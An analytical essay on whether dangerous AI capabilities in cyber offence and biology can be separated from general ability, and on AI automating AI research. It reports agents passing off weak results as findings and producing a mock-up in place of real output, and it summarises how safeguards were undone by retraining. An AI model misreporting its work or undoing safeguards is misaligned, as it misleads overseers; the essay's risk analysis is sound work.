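The best single case for the forecast comes from cyber security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company at first limited access to selected industry partners and open-source developers. In the company's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

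The change from one model to the next was abrupt. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had found flaws in part of the Firefox browser, which Mozilla later fixed. In several hundred attempts, it turned them into working attacks twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Carlini and colleagues report that company engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning.

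The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. One of its tests uses a cyber range, a simulated company network on which an AI agent must carry out a 32-step attack, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that the full attack would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, finishing in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

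AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The ranges are easier than many real targets because the agent starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended organisations, but left open whether it could attack well-defended ones.

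Two other findings make it less likely that the skill was peculiar to Anthropic's training. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the 32-step range, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cyber skill has also grown about as fast as software skill in general. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that frontier models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Its estimate for software engineering, based on data from the research non-profit METR, was 4.2 months.

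Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than the cyber trend predicted. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, calls Mythos about on trend for its size and training compute, though he gives no figures. He and AISI could both be right, because a model can perform as expected for its size and still exceed the trend over time if it is much larger than its predecessors.

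I would be cautious about generalising from this case for two reasons.

The statement about training comes from the developer, and "not explicitly" does not rule out a good deal of security material in ordinary coding data. Writing software is also closely related to breaking it. Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that made the model better at repairing flaws also made it better at exploiting them. The case therefore shows that a dangerous skill can come with progress in a related commercial skill that developers are working hard to improve. It is weaker evidence that progress in coding also makes models better at virology.

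### Why correlation does not settle separability

A developer might still have been able to remove the dangerous skill. In the invented example, suppose the developer of model E trains a second version on the same data minus everything about virology. This version might still score 70, 70 and 60 on the ordinary tests but drop to 25 on the quiz, the score expected from guessing. The rank correlation among the original five models would still be 0.9, but their developers all left the virology in, so we can't use it to predict what happens when one of them takes it out.

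The same pattern appears in schools, where pupils who know more French also tend to know more algebra, because older pupils have had more lessons in both. A school could still drop French without harming anyone's algebra. Larger AI models have likewise usually had more training in every subject, since developers train them on more text from much the same sources.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, and developers raise each one through separate work because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds, so more scores of the usual kind won't show which explanation is right.

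The variation that remains after removing the first component offers a little evidence for the contingent world. The second component in Epoch AI's data distinguishes models that are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that best fit this pattern are all versions of Claude, and Anthropic is known for concentrating on agentic coding. The component is only borderline significant, and Epoch AI calls it weak evidence.

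If dangerous skills don't come automatically with general ability, models wouldn't necessarily be safer, because developers are willing to pay for skills close to dangerous ones, such as coding and drug discovery. But it would be much more likely that dangerous skills could be separated from general ability. The direct way to test this is to change what one model learns and then measure everything else it can do.

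### Removing knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text. They trained one model on all the data and removed documents related to biological threats before training the others. The stricter version of their filter removed every document flagged by a keyword list, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. Another version used a small classifier to find and restore the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

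The filtered models did much worse on the WMDP biology questions. When they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, which makes test-taking tricks less useful, they did no better than chance. They showed no noticeable loss on tests of common sense, reading and 53 academic subjects outside biology. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training intended to restore the missing knowledge, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards, most of which developers add after the main training.

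The claim that dangerous skills can't be separated from general ability therefore looks wrong for specialised factual knowledge, at least in small models. These models were far weaker than a frontier chatbot, and the team stopped training once the unfiltered one got half of the WMDP biology questions right. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from what it still knows, and an experiment of this size couldn't detect that. A capable attacker could also manage 10,000 steps of retraining without much difficulty. O'Brien and colleagues think good data for the retraining would be harder to obtain, because the WMDP material alone cost over $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous material might be harder still to produce.

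The result is more encouraging than the result for Evo 2, where outsiders partly undid the filtering. The data available for retraining may explain the difference, but the two kinds of model are so unlike that the comparison is only rough.

Filtering seems to work less well on behaviour than on facts. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise scientific facts from a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts, while a tendency such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular fact. If they are right, filtering would help much more against misuse of a model's knowledge than against an agent that acts harmfully by itself.

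### Reasoning with supplied information

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. The filter had removed facts about dangerous biology but not the ability to read a passage and draw a conclusion from it. A model also needs that ability to help a doctor with a paper on cancer.

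The team could suppress some of this with a second method, circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics after training. Models with both protections resisted most attacks better than models with only one. But a determined attacker could still defeat every combination the team tested.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the missing information, a person could have searched for it directly, so the model adds little. This argument is fair for a single fact but less convincing for a model that can read fifty papers, notice which results conflict and apply them to a particular problem. Filtering probably helps most where the information is hard to find or nobody has written it down clearly.

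This limit could be useful to companies that keep their models' weights private. A company could train a model without the hazardous facts, keep them in a separate database and connect the database only for vetted users, such as vaccine researchers. Every user would get the same reasoning ability, but the company would control which facts the model could apply it to. The claim that dangerous skills can't be separated from general ability therefore holds up fairly well for reasoning. A developer can limit the facts a model reasons about, but no method in these experiments reliably removed the ability to reason about one dangerous subject while leaving it intact for the rest of biology.

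### Agentic skill

In the Mythos Preview tests, the model looked for vulnerabilities using general agentic skill, the ability to carry a long task through. Carlini and colleagues ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding agent, with a short instruction to look for a vulnerability. The model read code, formed a guess, ran the program to check it and repeated the process, much as it would when fixing a bug for a customer. Removing this skill to prevent hacking would also remove what customers pay for.

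The part specific to an attack may be easier to hold back. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 shortly after Mythos Preview, and the AI news site The Decoder reports that the company experimented during training with reducing certain cyber skills while leaving others alone. Accuracy on a test of reasoning about office documents rose from 57.1% for Opus 4.6 to 80.6% for Opus 4.7, and coding and reasoning about biological molecules also improved. Cyber skill did not improve with them, and the AI blogger Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a reading of Anthropic's safety documentation, summarises the new model as ahead of Opus 4.6 in general and similar to it in cyber.

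This is the closest thing to a test of separability in a frontier model, though a rough one. No version of Opus 4.7 trained without the restraint has been published, so nobody outside the company can say how much cyber skill the restraint prevented or how much it weakened other skills. The cyber skill may also be suppressed rather than absent. If so, further training might bring it back, as has often happened with skills suppressed by other safeguards that developers added late.

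A model can also be good at one skill and poor at a closely related one without anyone planning it. A month before the Mythos Preview announcement, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and its success rate at developing attacks by itself was close to zero. The gap closed with the next major model, so a regulator could have relied on it only briefly.

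Developers can deliberately widen such gaps by tuning a model for one field. Epoch AI notes that they are investing heavily in specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries. A model tuned this way could become much more dangerous in one field while its general score hardly changed, so the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks, could easily miss the change. Even the ordinary benchmarks that feed into the index have correlations with it ranging from 0.46 to 0.96. Regulators who use general scores would therefore still need direct tests in the fields where an unexpected capability would do the most harm.

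## Research agents that use and build specialised tools

Specialised biological models are hard to use. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a journalist with a doctorate in neuroscience describes looking up a protein in AlphaFold's public database and making little sense of the results. Many other tools have no website, so users must download code, prepare the inputs in the right format and fix whatever breaks. An AI agent could do that work for them, which leads to a second argument for controlling general-purpose models first. If a capable research agent multiplies the danger of every specialised tool its user can obtain, restricting one agent could do as much good as restricting hundreds of tools.

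Righetti and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. An agent could use an existing biological model on someone's behalf, help to alter a model (for instance by undoing a safeguard), or help to build a new one. Researchers have tested several times how agents use existing models, but have done little testing of how they alter them. Apparently nobody has published a test of an agent building a harmful model.

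Whatever the tests show, the argument is about tools that predict or design something new, not every tool. Many biological tools only display or annotate what scientists already know, and making those easier to use adds little danger.

### Choosing and running biological tools

The broadest test is RAND's *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), which covered agents built on seven models released between February and April 2026. Four were closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, and three had open weights.

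The first part consisted of 61 questions about which tool suits a task. Of these, 32 named a function, such as generating protein structures, and 29 described a project with some potential for harm. The agents could search the web and answered each question twice, once choosing from a list of 53 tools and once without a list. Six of the seven agents scored above 80% on the function questions when they had the list, and all did slightly worse without it. On the project questions, many scores were between about 30% and 70%. Refusals by the closed models explain part of the drop, but the open-weight models rarely refused and also did worse. Lee and colleagues wrote the two sets separately, so the project questions may just have been harder.

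In the second part, each agent received a tool's code and had to run it. One tool, EVEscape, predicts which mutations help a virus to escape antibodies, and the task was to reproduce its developers' published results. The other, ESM3, designs proteins, and the task was to redesign a known protein. Agents had ten attempts at each version of a task. Those that didn't refuse often succeeded, though seldom every time, and many failures came from a single mistake in otherwise sensible work. Grok 4.3, for example, often treated the computer as too weak to run ESM3 and produced a mock-up instead. A user who noticed could have corrected this with one message, so Lee and colleagues think their results may understate what a person and an agent could do together.

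Refusals and content filters stopped Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on most of the tasks involving viral proteins. The open-weight models did about as well as the closed ones on a harmless protein, but that task was probably too easy to reveal a gap.

The RAND results show that agents can run these tools, but that is not enough to support the argument. Nobody attempted the tasks without an agent, so there is no way to calculate uplift. The software was already installed, and no laboratory checked whether the redesigned proteins would work. But progress seems to have been quick. Lee and colleagues mention an earlier OpenAI test in which a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o completed an AlphaFold task 10% of the time and o1 never did.

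Agents have more trouble when a project needs several tools in a row. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* is a benchmark in which an agent must retrieve a protein's structure, plan a redesign, generate variants with one biological model and check them with another. Three of the six frontier models tested refused every task. The other three varied, and even the best of them were inconsistent at planning and at applying biological information when using the tools. The models that refused may have been the most capable, so it is hard to say what the best available agent could do.

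### Agents against trained biologists

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) provides the human comparison that the RAND study lacks. It tested eight models as agents against biologists who had a doctorate or equivalent industry experience and had used the programming language Python for at least two years. The biologists had up to five hours for each task and no help from AI. Two of the tasks were ordinary laboratory preparation, scored from 0 to 1.

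| Task | Biologists' average | Lowest model average | Highest model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence | 0.33 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Write code for a robot that assembles DNA | 0.20 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

The models scored lower and refused more often on a third task, which concerned screening DNA orders and had no published protocol. Some biologists did at least as well as several of the models that attempted it.

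Every model beat the median biologist, but the best biologists did better than the averages in the table suggest. On the fragment task, three of the eight models ranked at the 58th percentile among 12 biologists, so five of the 12 did at least as well as those models. One biologist equalled the model with the perfect score. The other seven must have scored close to zero, because the biologists' overall average was only 0.33.

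That split probably reflects the format more than biology. Liu and colleagues point out that an expert would normally design fragments with dedicated software instead of writing a script, and they found coding errors in several of the biologists' submissions. The safest reading is that agents can now do well-documented computer work about as well as a good biologist who also programs. It is still unclear whether they beat a good biologist who uses familiar software.

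Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task on a real machine. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the code from a commercial kit's instructions and photographs of the robot's layout, and a person relayed any error messages. All three runs assembled the DNA correctly. This was a routine technique with a supplier's test DNA, a long way from producing a virus, but it suggests that a robot can replace some of the manual skill a novice lacks, once someone has bought and set up the robot.

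### Altering models and building new ones

The main evidence on altered models is a case study by Righetti and colleagues, in which a non-biologist with a coding agent partly undid the exclusion of data from a genome model's training in a weekend for about $760. The researchers judged the actual risk to be low. The non-biologist had worked as an AI engineer, so we can infer little from the result about people who lack both biology and AI skills. Nobody attempted the same task without an agent for comparison, and the altered model's improvement on new test cases was not statistically significant.

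Biologists had already done something similar, but it may now take less expertise. Righetti and colleagues are almost certain that the agent made the work easier, and that seems right even though there was no control group.

The case for the third channel, building new models, is an extrapolation. Coding agents are getting better at the engineering work behind AI models, and biological models need less of that work than frontier models do. Righetti and colleagues see early signs that people are using agents to build biological models. If somebody built a model for one harmful purpose, it would presumably have no safeguards, so this channel could matter more than the other two.

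The main obstacle is again data, which an agent can't create by writing code. It could perhaps gather measurements scattered across published papers, but that would help only where the measurements exist. The lack of evidence is also partly due to a lack of testing. According to Righetti and colleagues, most developers of frontier language models check whether their models give dangerous biological information or operate biological tools, but don't appear to check systematically whether the models can alter or build such tools.

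### Novices at the computer

An agent's effect on a person is harder to measure than its score on a test. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions, and the other 47, who had some programming experience, did coding tasks. Participants could use several chatbots, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for some tasks and only the internet for others.

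Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a large effect of about 3.4-fold. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The odds of a right answer roughly quadrupled, from about 0.05 (5 right for every 95 wrong) to about 0.20 (17 right for every 83 wrong).

Novices with AI did better than experts without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On a virology test, for instance, the novices averaged 0.277 and the experts 0.222. The comparison somewhat favours the novices, because they had ample time and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

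Two other results are more relevant to agents. First, the models often did better alone than when novices directed them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.492 alone, while novices with AI averaged 0.253. An agent that needs less direction might therefore achieve more than these novices did. Second, AI made no clear difference on a long virology task where every participant was given the key scientific paper. Some of AI's benefit on other tasks may therefore have come from finding the right source, although the researchers had also mistakenly left out part of the virology task's instructions.

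Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. Refusals were far more common in RAND's 2026 tests, at least among the closed models. Some developers may have tightened their safeguards since, but the tasks were also different.

### Novices in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading chatbots of mid-2025 with their safety filters off. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and no human guidance. The core series of tasks was to keep human cells growing, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus, which together imitate how scientists make a virus from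 its genetic sequence.

| Measure | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on computer tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | about 5% | just over 17% |
| Completed the core laboratory sequence (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Completed the cell-growing task (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The middle row doesn't show that AI fails to help, because only nine people finished the sequence. One more success in the AI group would have made the two groups almost equal. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds.

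Hong and colleagues pooled all five laboratory tasks in an analysis they added afterwards. They estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The results fit anything from slight harm to more than a doubling of the chance of success, but an average improvement much larger than that is unlikely for these people and models. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and the AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

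The trial made the task easier than it would be in reality by leaving out some obstacles, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and simplifying others. But it also limited the help participants got, giving them chatbots rather than agents and only four hours of training in how to use them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. Earlier laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer. No published laboratory trial seems to have tested 2026 models or measured how much AI helps experts. The second gap is serious if specialised tools mostly serve experts.

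### Why both results can be true

The two studies measured different parts of the work. One tested written answers, while the other tested laboratory work, where even a correct instruction has to be carried out by someone who may never have kept cells alive. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, which makes sense if the hard part was seeing how to perform the physical steps.

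Novices also struggle to tell good advice from bad. In the DNA-assembly task, the chatbots often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and participants with AI ordered the right materials no more often than those without it. An expert, or an agent that could check its own work, might have caught such mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4, from a family of models available to the trial's participants, scored 0.96 on ABC-Bench's fragment-design task, where it could write and run code. The two tasks were not identical, but some of what looked like a laboratory obstacle in 2025 was probably a computational problem that agents can now handle.

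Studies can also reach different results because they measure different steps of a project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project needs a correct design, which a novice gets 5% of the time, and then laboratory work that succeeds 2% of the time. The chance of completing both is 0.1%, or one in 1,000. If AI raises the success rate for design to 17% but doesn't change the rate for laboratory work, the overall chance becomes 0.34%, or about one in 300. A study of the design work would correctly find a large effect, while a study of the laboratory work would correctly find none.

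In this example, AI multiplies the danger by 3.4, but the result is still small, and it is still zero for someone with no chance of managing the laboratory work. Whether people call the uplift alarming or negligible tends to depend on whether they look at the multiplier or the total. The disagreement only matters in practice once there is a decent estimate of how many people would try.

### Whether the combination creates a new risk

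The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop frontier AI, argues in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents and biological tools together may create risks "that neither technology presents to the same degree in isolation". An agent could choose and run the tools for a novice and interpret their results. For an expert, it could connect several tools into one design process and work through far more candidates than a person could. The brief draws on conversations with experts and existing studies, and includes no new experiments.

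Testing the claim properly would take four groups: people with neither technology, people with only the biological tools, people with only an agent, and people with both. Suppose their success rates were 2%, 3%, 5% and 20%, respectively. The tools alone would add 1 percentage point and the agent alone would add 3, but together they would add 18. The extra 14 points would be the risk from combining them. None of the studies described here has this design. Zhang and colleagues compared people with and without chatbots, and Lee and colleagues tested agents with biological tools but had no human participants.

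The best support so far comes from medicine. Righetti and colleagues cite 2025 work in which AI agents built a pipeline of biological models that designed working nanobodies, small relatives of antibodies. A chatbot could hardly have designed them without those models, which could not have planned the project themselves. Trained researchers took part, though, so the example only shows how agents and specialised models together can help people who already have a laboratory.

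The obvious objection is that an agent doesn't supply the missing data, materials or practical laboratory skill that make a biological weapon hard to build, and it doesn't make anyone want to kill people. The trial by Hong and colleagues supports the point about skill, at least for novices in 2025. On motive, Transformer notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare.

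I find the point about motive less reassuring than it first sounds. If attacks are rare because people with the skill seldom have the motive, an agent that gives the skill to people with the motive weakens that protection. The points about data and materials are stronger, because greater intelligence does little to overcome those limits. The Frontier Model Forum partly concedes this, allowing that an agent might ease the practical burden of a harmful project without changing the underlying scientific problem. It also expects cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, to reduce the need for hands-on skill. If they do, the objection that attacks require such skill will weaken well before the objections about data and materials.

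### When the agent or the tool sets the limit

The claim that agents multiply the danger of specialised tools holds up best where a tool already works well and the user can do the laboratory work but not the computing. The agent then limits what the user can do, so a better agent directly increases the danger. Lee and colleagues consider a similar user, who has a background in the life sciences but no expertise in these tools. Tens of thousands of people may have the relevant laboratory skills, by the estimate mentioned earlier, and many of them have presumably never run a protein-design model. None of the trials above measured uplift in this group, although agents probably matter most for it.

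When no tool reliably predicts the relevant property, the tool, or more often the data behind it, limits what an agent can do. A better agent would then mostly produce more designs that don't work. Lee and colleagues suggest that an agent might cope with an imperfect tool by generating many candidates and filtering out the bad ones. This works only if the agent can identify the bad ones, which requires another accurate model or a laboratory test. Both are hard to obtain for traits such as how easily a virus spreads between people.

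An agent mainly saves time for experts who can already run the tools. If a project needs 20 days of computer work and 80 days of laboratory work, an agent that does the computer work ten times faster shortens the project from 100 days to 82. A biological model accurate enough to halve the laboratory work shortens it to 60. Such experts gain more from the better specialised model, unless their agent can also build that model.

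A complete novice without a laboratory gains little from either. Evidence from 2025 suggests that most such people were limited by a lack of hands-on skill, and a more accurate protein model would not have helped them keep cells alive. Agents could change this by giving clearer guidance at the bench or running robots, and the three successful robot runs are an early sign that they might.

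## AI systems that do AI research

An agent that could build a harmful biological model could probably build other kinds of model too. The skill it needs is AI research, which means designing training methods, writing the code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. Some researchers want stricter controls on this skill than on any other. A system that has it could produce dangerous abilities in fields nobody was monitoring, perhaps faster than anyone could test for them.

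This argument contains four claims, and some could be true without the others. AI that does AI research could raise ability in many domains. It could shorten the time that developers and governments have to notice a new danger and respond. Both effects could occur inside a company before it releases anything. A thief who stole such a model could also use it to help build better ones.

Only the claim about time depends heavily on progress speeding up. A company could build a dangerous system in secret at today's pace, and a stolen model would be a problem even if it improved slowly. But most of the debate is about acceleration, often called recursive self-improvement, and there is now a fairly clear account of what it would require.

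### The feedback condition

Most technologies help to improve themselves to some extent. Engineers use computers to design better computers, for example, and this hasn't caused a runaway process. Improvements also tend to get harder to find, so a runaway process would require the help to grow faster than the difficulty.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress speeds up even when nobody adds human researchers or training computation. Their condition can be simplified to one ratio:

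feedback strength = extra research effort that one gain in AI ability provides ÷ extra research effort that the next gain requires

"Requires" here means the extra effort needed for the next gain to arrive as quickly as the last one. Each gain comes sooner than the one before if the value is above 1, and takes longer if it is below 1, unless people add more researchers or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues measure gains in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate that each new point requires about 15% more research effort, based on two other estimates. A 2.7-fold improvement in algorithmic efficiency (reaching the same ability with 1/2.7 of the training computation) adds about 6.5 points. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so each 1% increase in effort has accompanied an increase of about 1% in efficiency. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives the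 15% figure.

In the table, the 9% is their rough estimate of what a point has recently provided, and the 20% is invented. The last row assumes that doubling the effort doubles the speed.

| | Below one | Above one |
|---|---|---|
| Extra effort that one point provides | 9% | 20% |
| Extra effort that the next point requires | 15% | 15% |
| Feedback strength | 0.6 | 1.33 |
| Time per point after ten more points | about 70% longer | about 35% shorter |

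Even a ratio of 1.33 produces a fairly gentle acceleration at first. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth towards infinite ability at a fixed date also requires the time each loop takes to shrink rapidly towards zero. If every new model still takes a few months to train and test, progress could be faster than exponential without becoming infinite. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also models this delay separately, and allows for some of each gain to be lost before the successor is finished. For a regulator, a loop that takes a year is a very different problem from one that takes a week, even if the ratio is the same.

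### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening. They compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Later, Anthropic staff surveyed about Claude reported a roughly fourfold increase in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that increase gives their estimate of about 9% a point, compounded.

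The fourfold figure is probably too high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, warned that well-calibrated answers to staff surveys of this kind are difficult to get. METR's own survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold increase over the same 16 points would be only about 4% per point, which gives a feedback strength of 0.3.

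Other reasonable assumptions raise the ratio. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year. Using tenfold instead of threefold, with everything else unchanged, cuts the required effort to about 7% per point and raises the feedback strength to roughly 1.2. The ratio would fall again if research effort has also grown faster than they assumed, which seems likely. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

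The 9% is also an average, and the latest points may have raised productivity more than the early ones. If the first eight points raised productivity 1.3-fold and the last eight brought the rest of the increase, each recent point would have added about 15%, which is close to the threshold. "Below one" is a sensible best guess, but regulators should not rely on it for long.

### What research agents can do alone

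METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much an agent can do by itself. It is the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, which was "at least" 16 hours and at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. The hours describe how long the task takes a person, so the result doesn't mean that the model can be left alone for 16 hours.

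METR's tasks are mostly software work that somebody can check. AI research includes much similar work, such as making a training run faster, and agents do well at it. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people who spend 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but often fail at complex debugging.

Open-ended research is different because nobody can write the scoring program in advance. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on it with a method called shadow evaluation. The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, separate credits for running experiments on graphics chips, and open web access. The papers' human authors then graded the results as they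 would a conference submission.

The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas close to the authors' own, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. They asked for dozens of AI reviews, none of which recommended acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

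The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The original researchers had also spent months on their questions, and Kirgis and colleagues did not test what a human team could do in six days. But grader bias does not easily explain the unspent money or the papers that broke the conference's length limit. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software produced nearly all of the same failures.

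Anthropic has some contrary evidence. Cunningham and colleagues report that it compared Claude models' decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of its human researchers. Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Choosing a good next step may be easier than noticing, on the third day of a project, that it should start again. If so, agents could speed up research a great deal while people still decide which projects to abandon. METR raised this possibility in its review, arguing that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI research could accelerate before full automation.

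### What the companies report

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published measurements of AI's role in their own research. *AI is now building AI*, by Raj, describes Anthropic's index, which rates the company's research work from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, with no human involvement. At level 4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at level 4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI at least does large pieces of the work under close direction, and none was at level 5.

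The rise is striking, but it doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because a person still has to supervise.

The ratings are also hard to check. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based them on internal work records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI work.

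OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of their own. Yet over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. The agents' output also included very little high-level planning.

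Both companies have reason to overstate this progress, since it impresses investors, and perhaps also to understate it when governments are considering new rules. Still, the figures fit the results from Kirgis and colleagues reasonably well. Agents now do a large share of the work of building and running experiments, while people make most of the decisions.

Forecasts vary partly because they concern different events. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective computation (training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple in speed by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because chips could still limit how fast an automated research team progresses.

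### Whether chips and experiments limit the loop

An agent can write the code for an experiment in minutes and then wait days for the chips to run it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. If each new idea needs a large experiment, a company with ten times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips would mostly have more experiments waiting to run.

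Some algorithmic improvements also help only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that puts algorithmic progress at about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. An agent could discover a better method that helps little until the company buys more chips.

AI may also exhaust the gains available from the part of the work it improves. Suppose a training run has two equally expensive stages and AI can improve only one. Making that stage ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, and making it free cuts it by half. The cost then falls no further until AI gets better at the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which feedback is briefly strong and then fades.

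None of this shows that a limited supply of chips will stop the loop. Nobody has a good estimate of how far clever researchers can make up for fewer experiments, and the one attempt that Cunningham and colleagues cite was inconclusive. The total supply of chips is also growing about 3.3-fold a year. Companies can spend the revenue from more capable models on computation, which creates another feedback loop, although a slower one because chips and data centres take time to build.

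The objection is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt a sudden explosion driven by software alone than to doubt a few years of unusually fast progress. Progress at that pace could be enough to overwhelm a regulator with a few dozen technical staff.

Computation also moves easily between projects. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computation allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week, but an increase for other models offset about 85% of the drop. A rule that covers only one dangerous model may redirect a company's research without slowing it much. A rule would probably have to cover all of the developer's research to slow the loop.

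### Which abilities would improve

AI research may not raise ability in many domains, because the loop requires improvement in only one ability, finding better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow capability and show that it could accelerate without a similar acceleration in the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. They expect the fastest progress where a computer can easily check the answer, as in software and mathematics.

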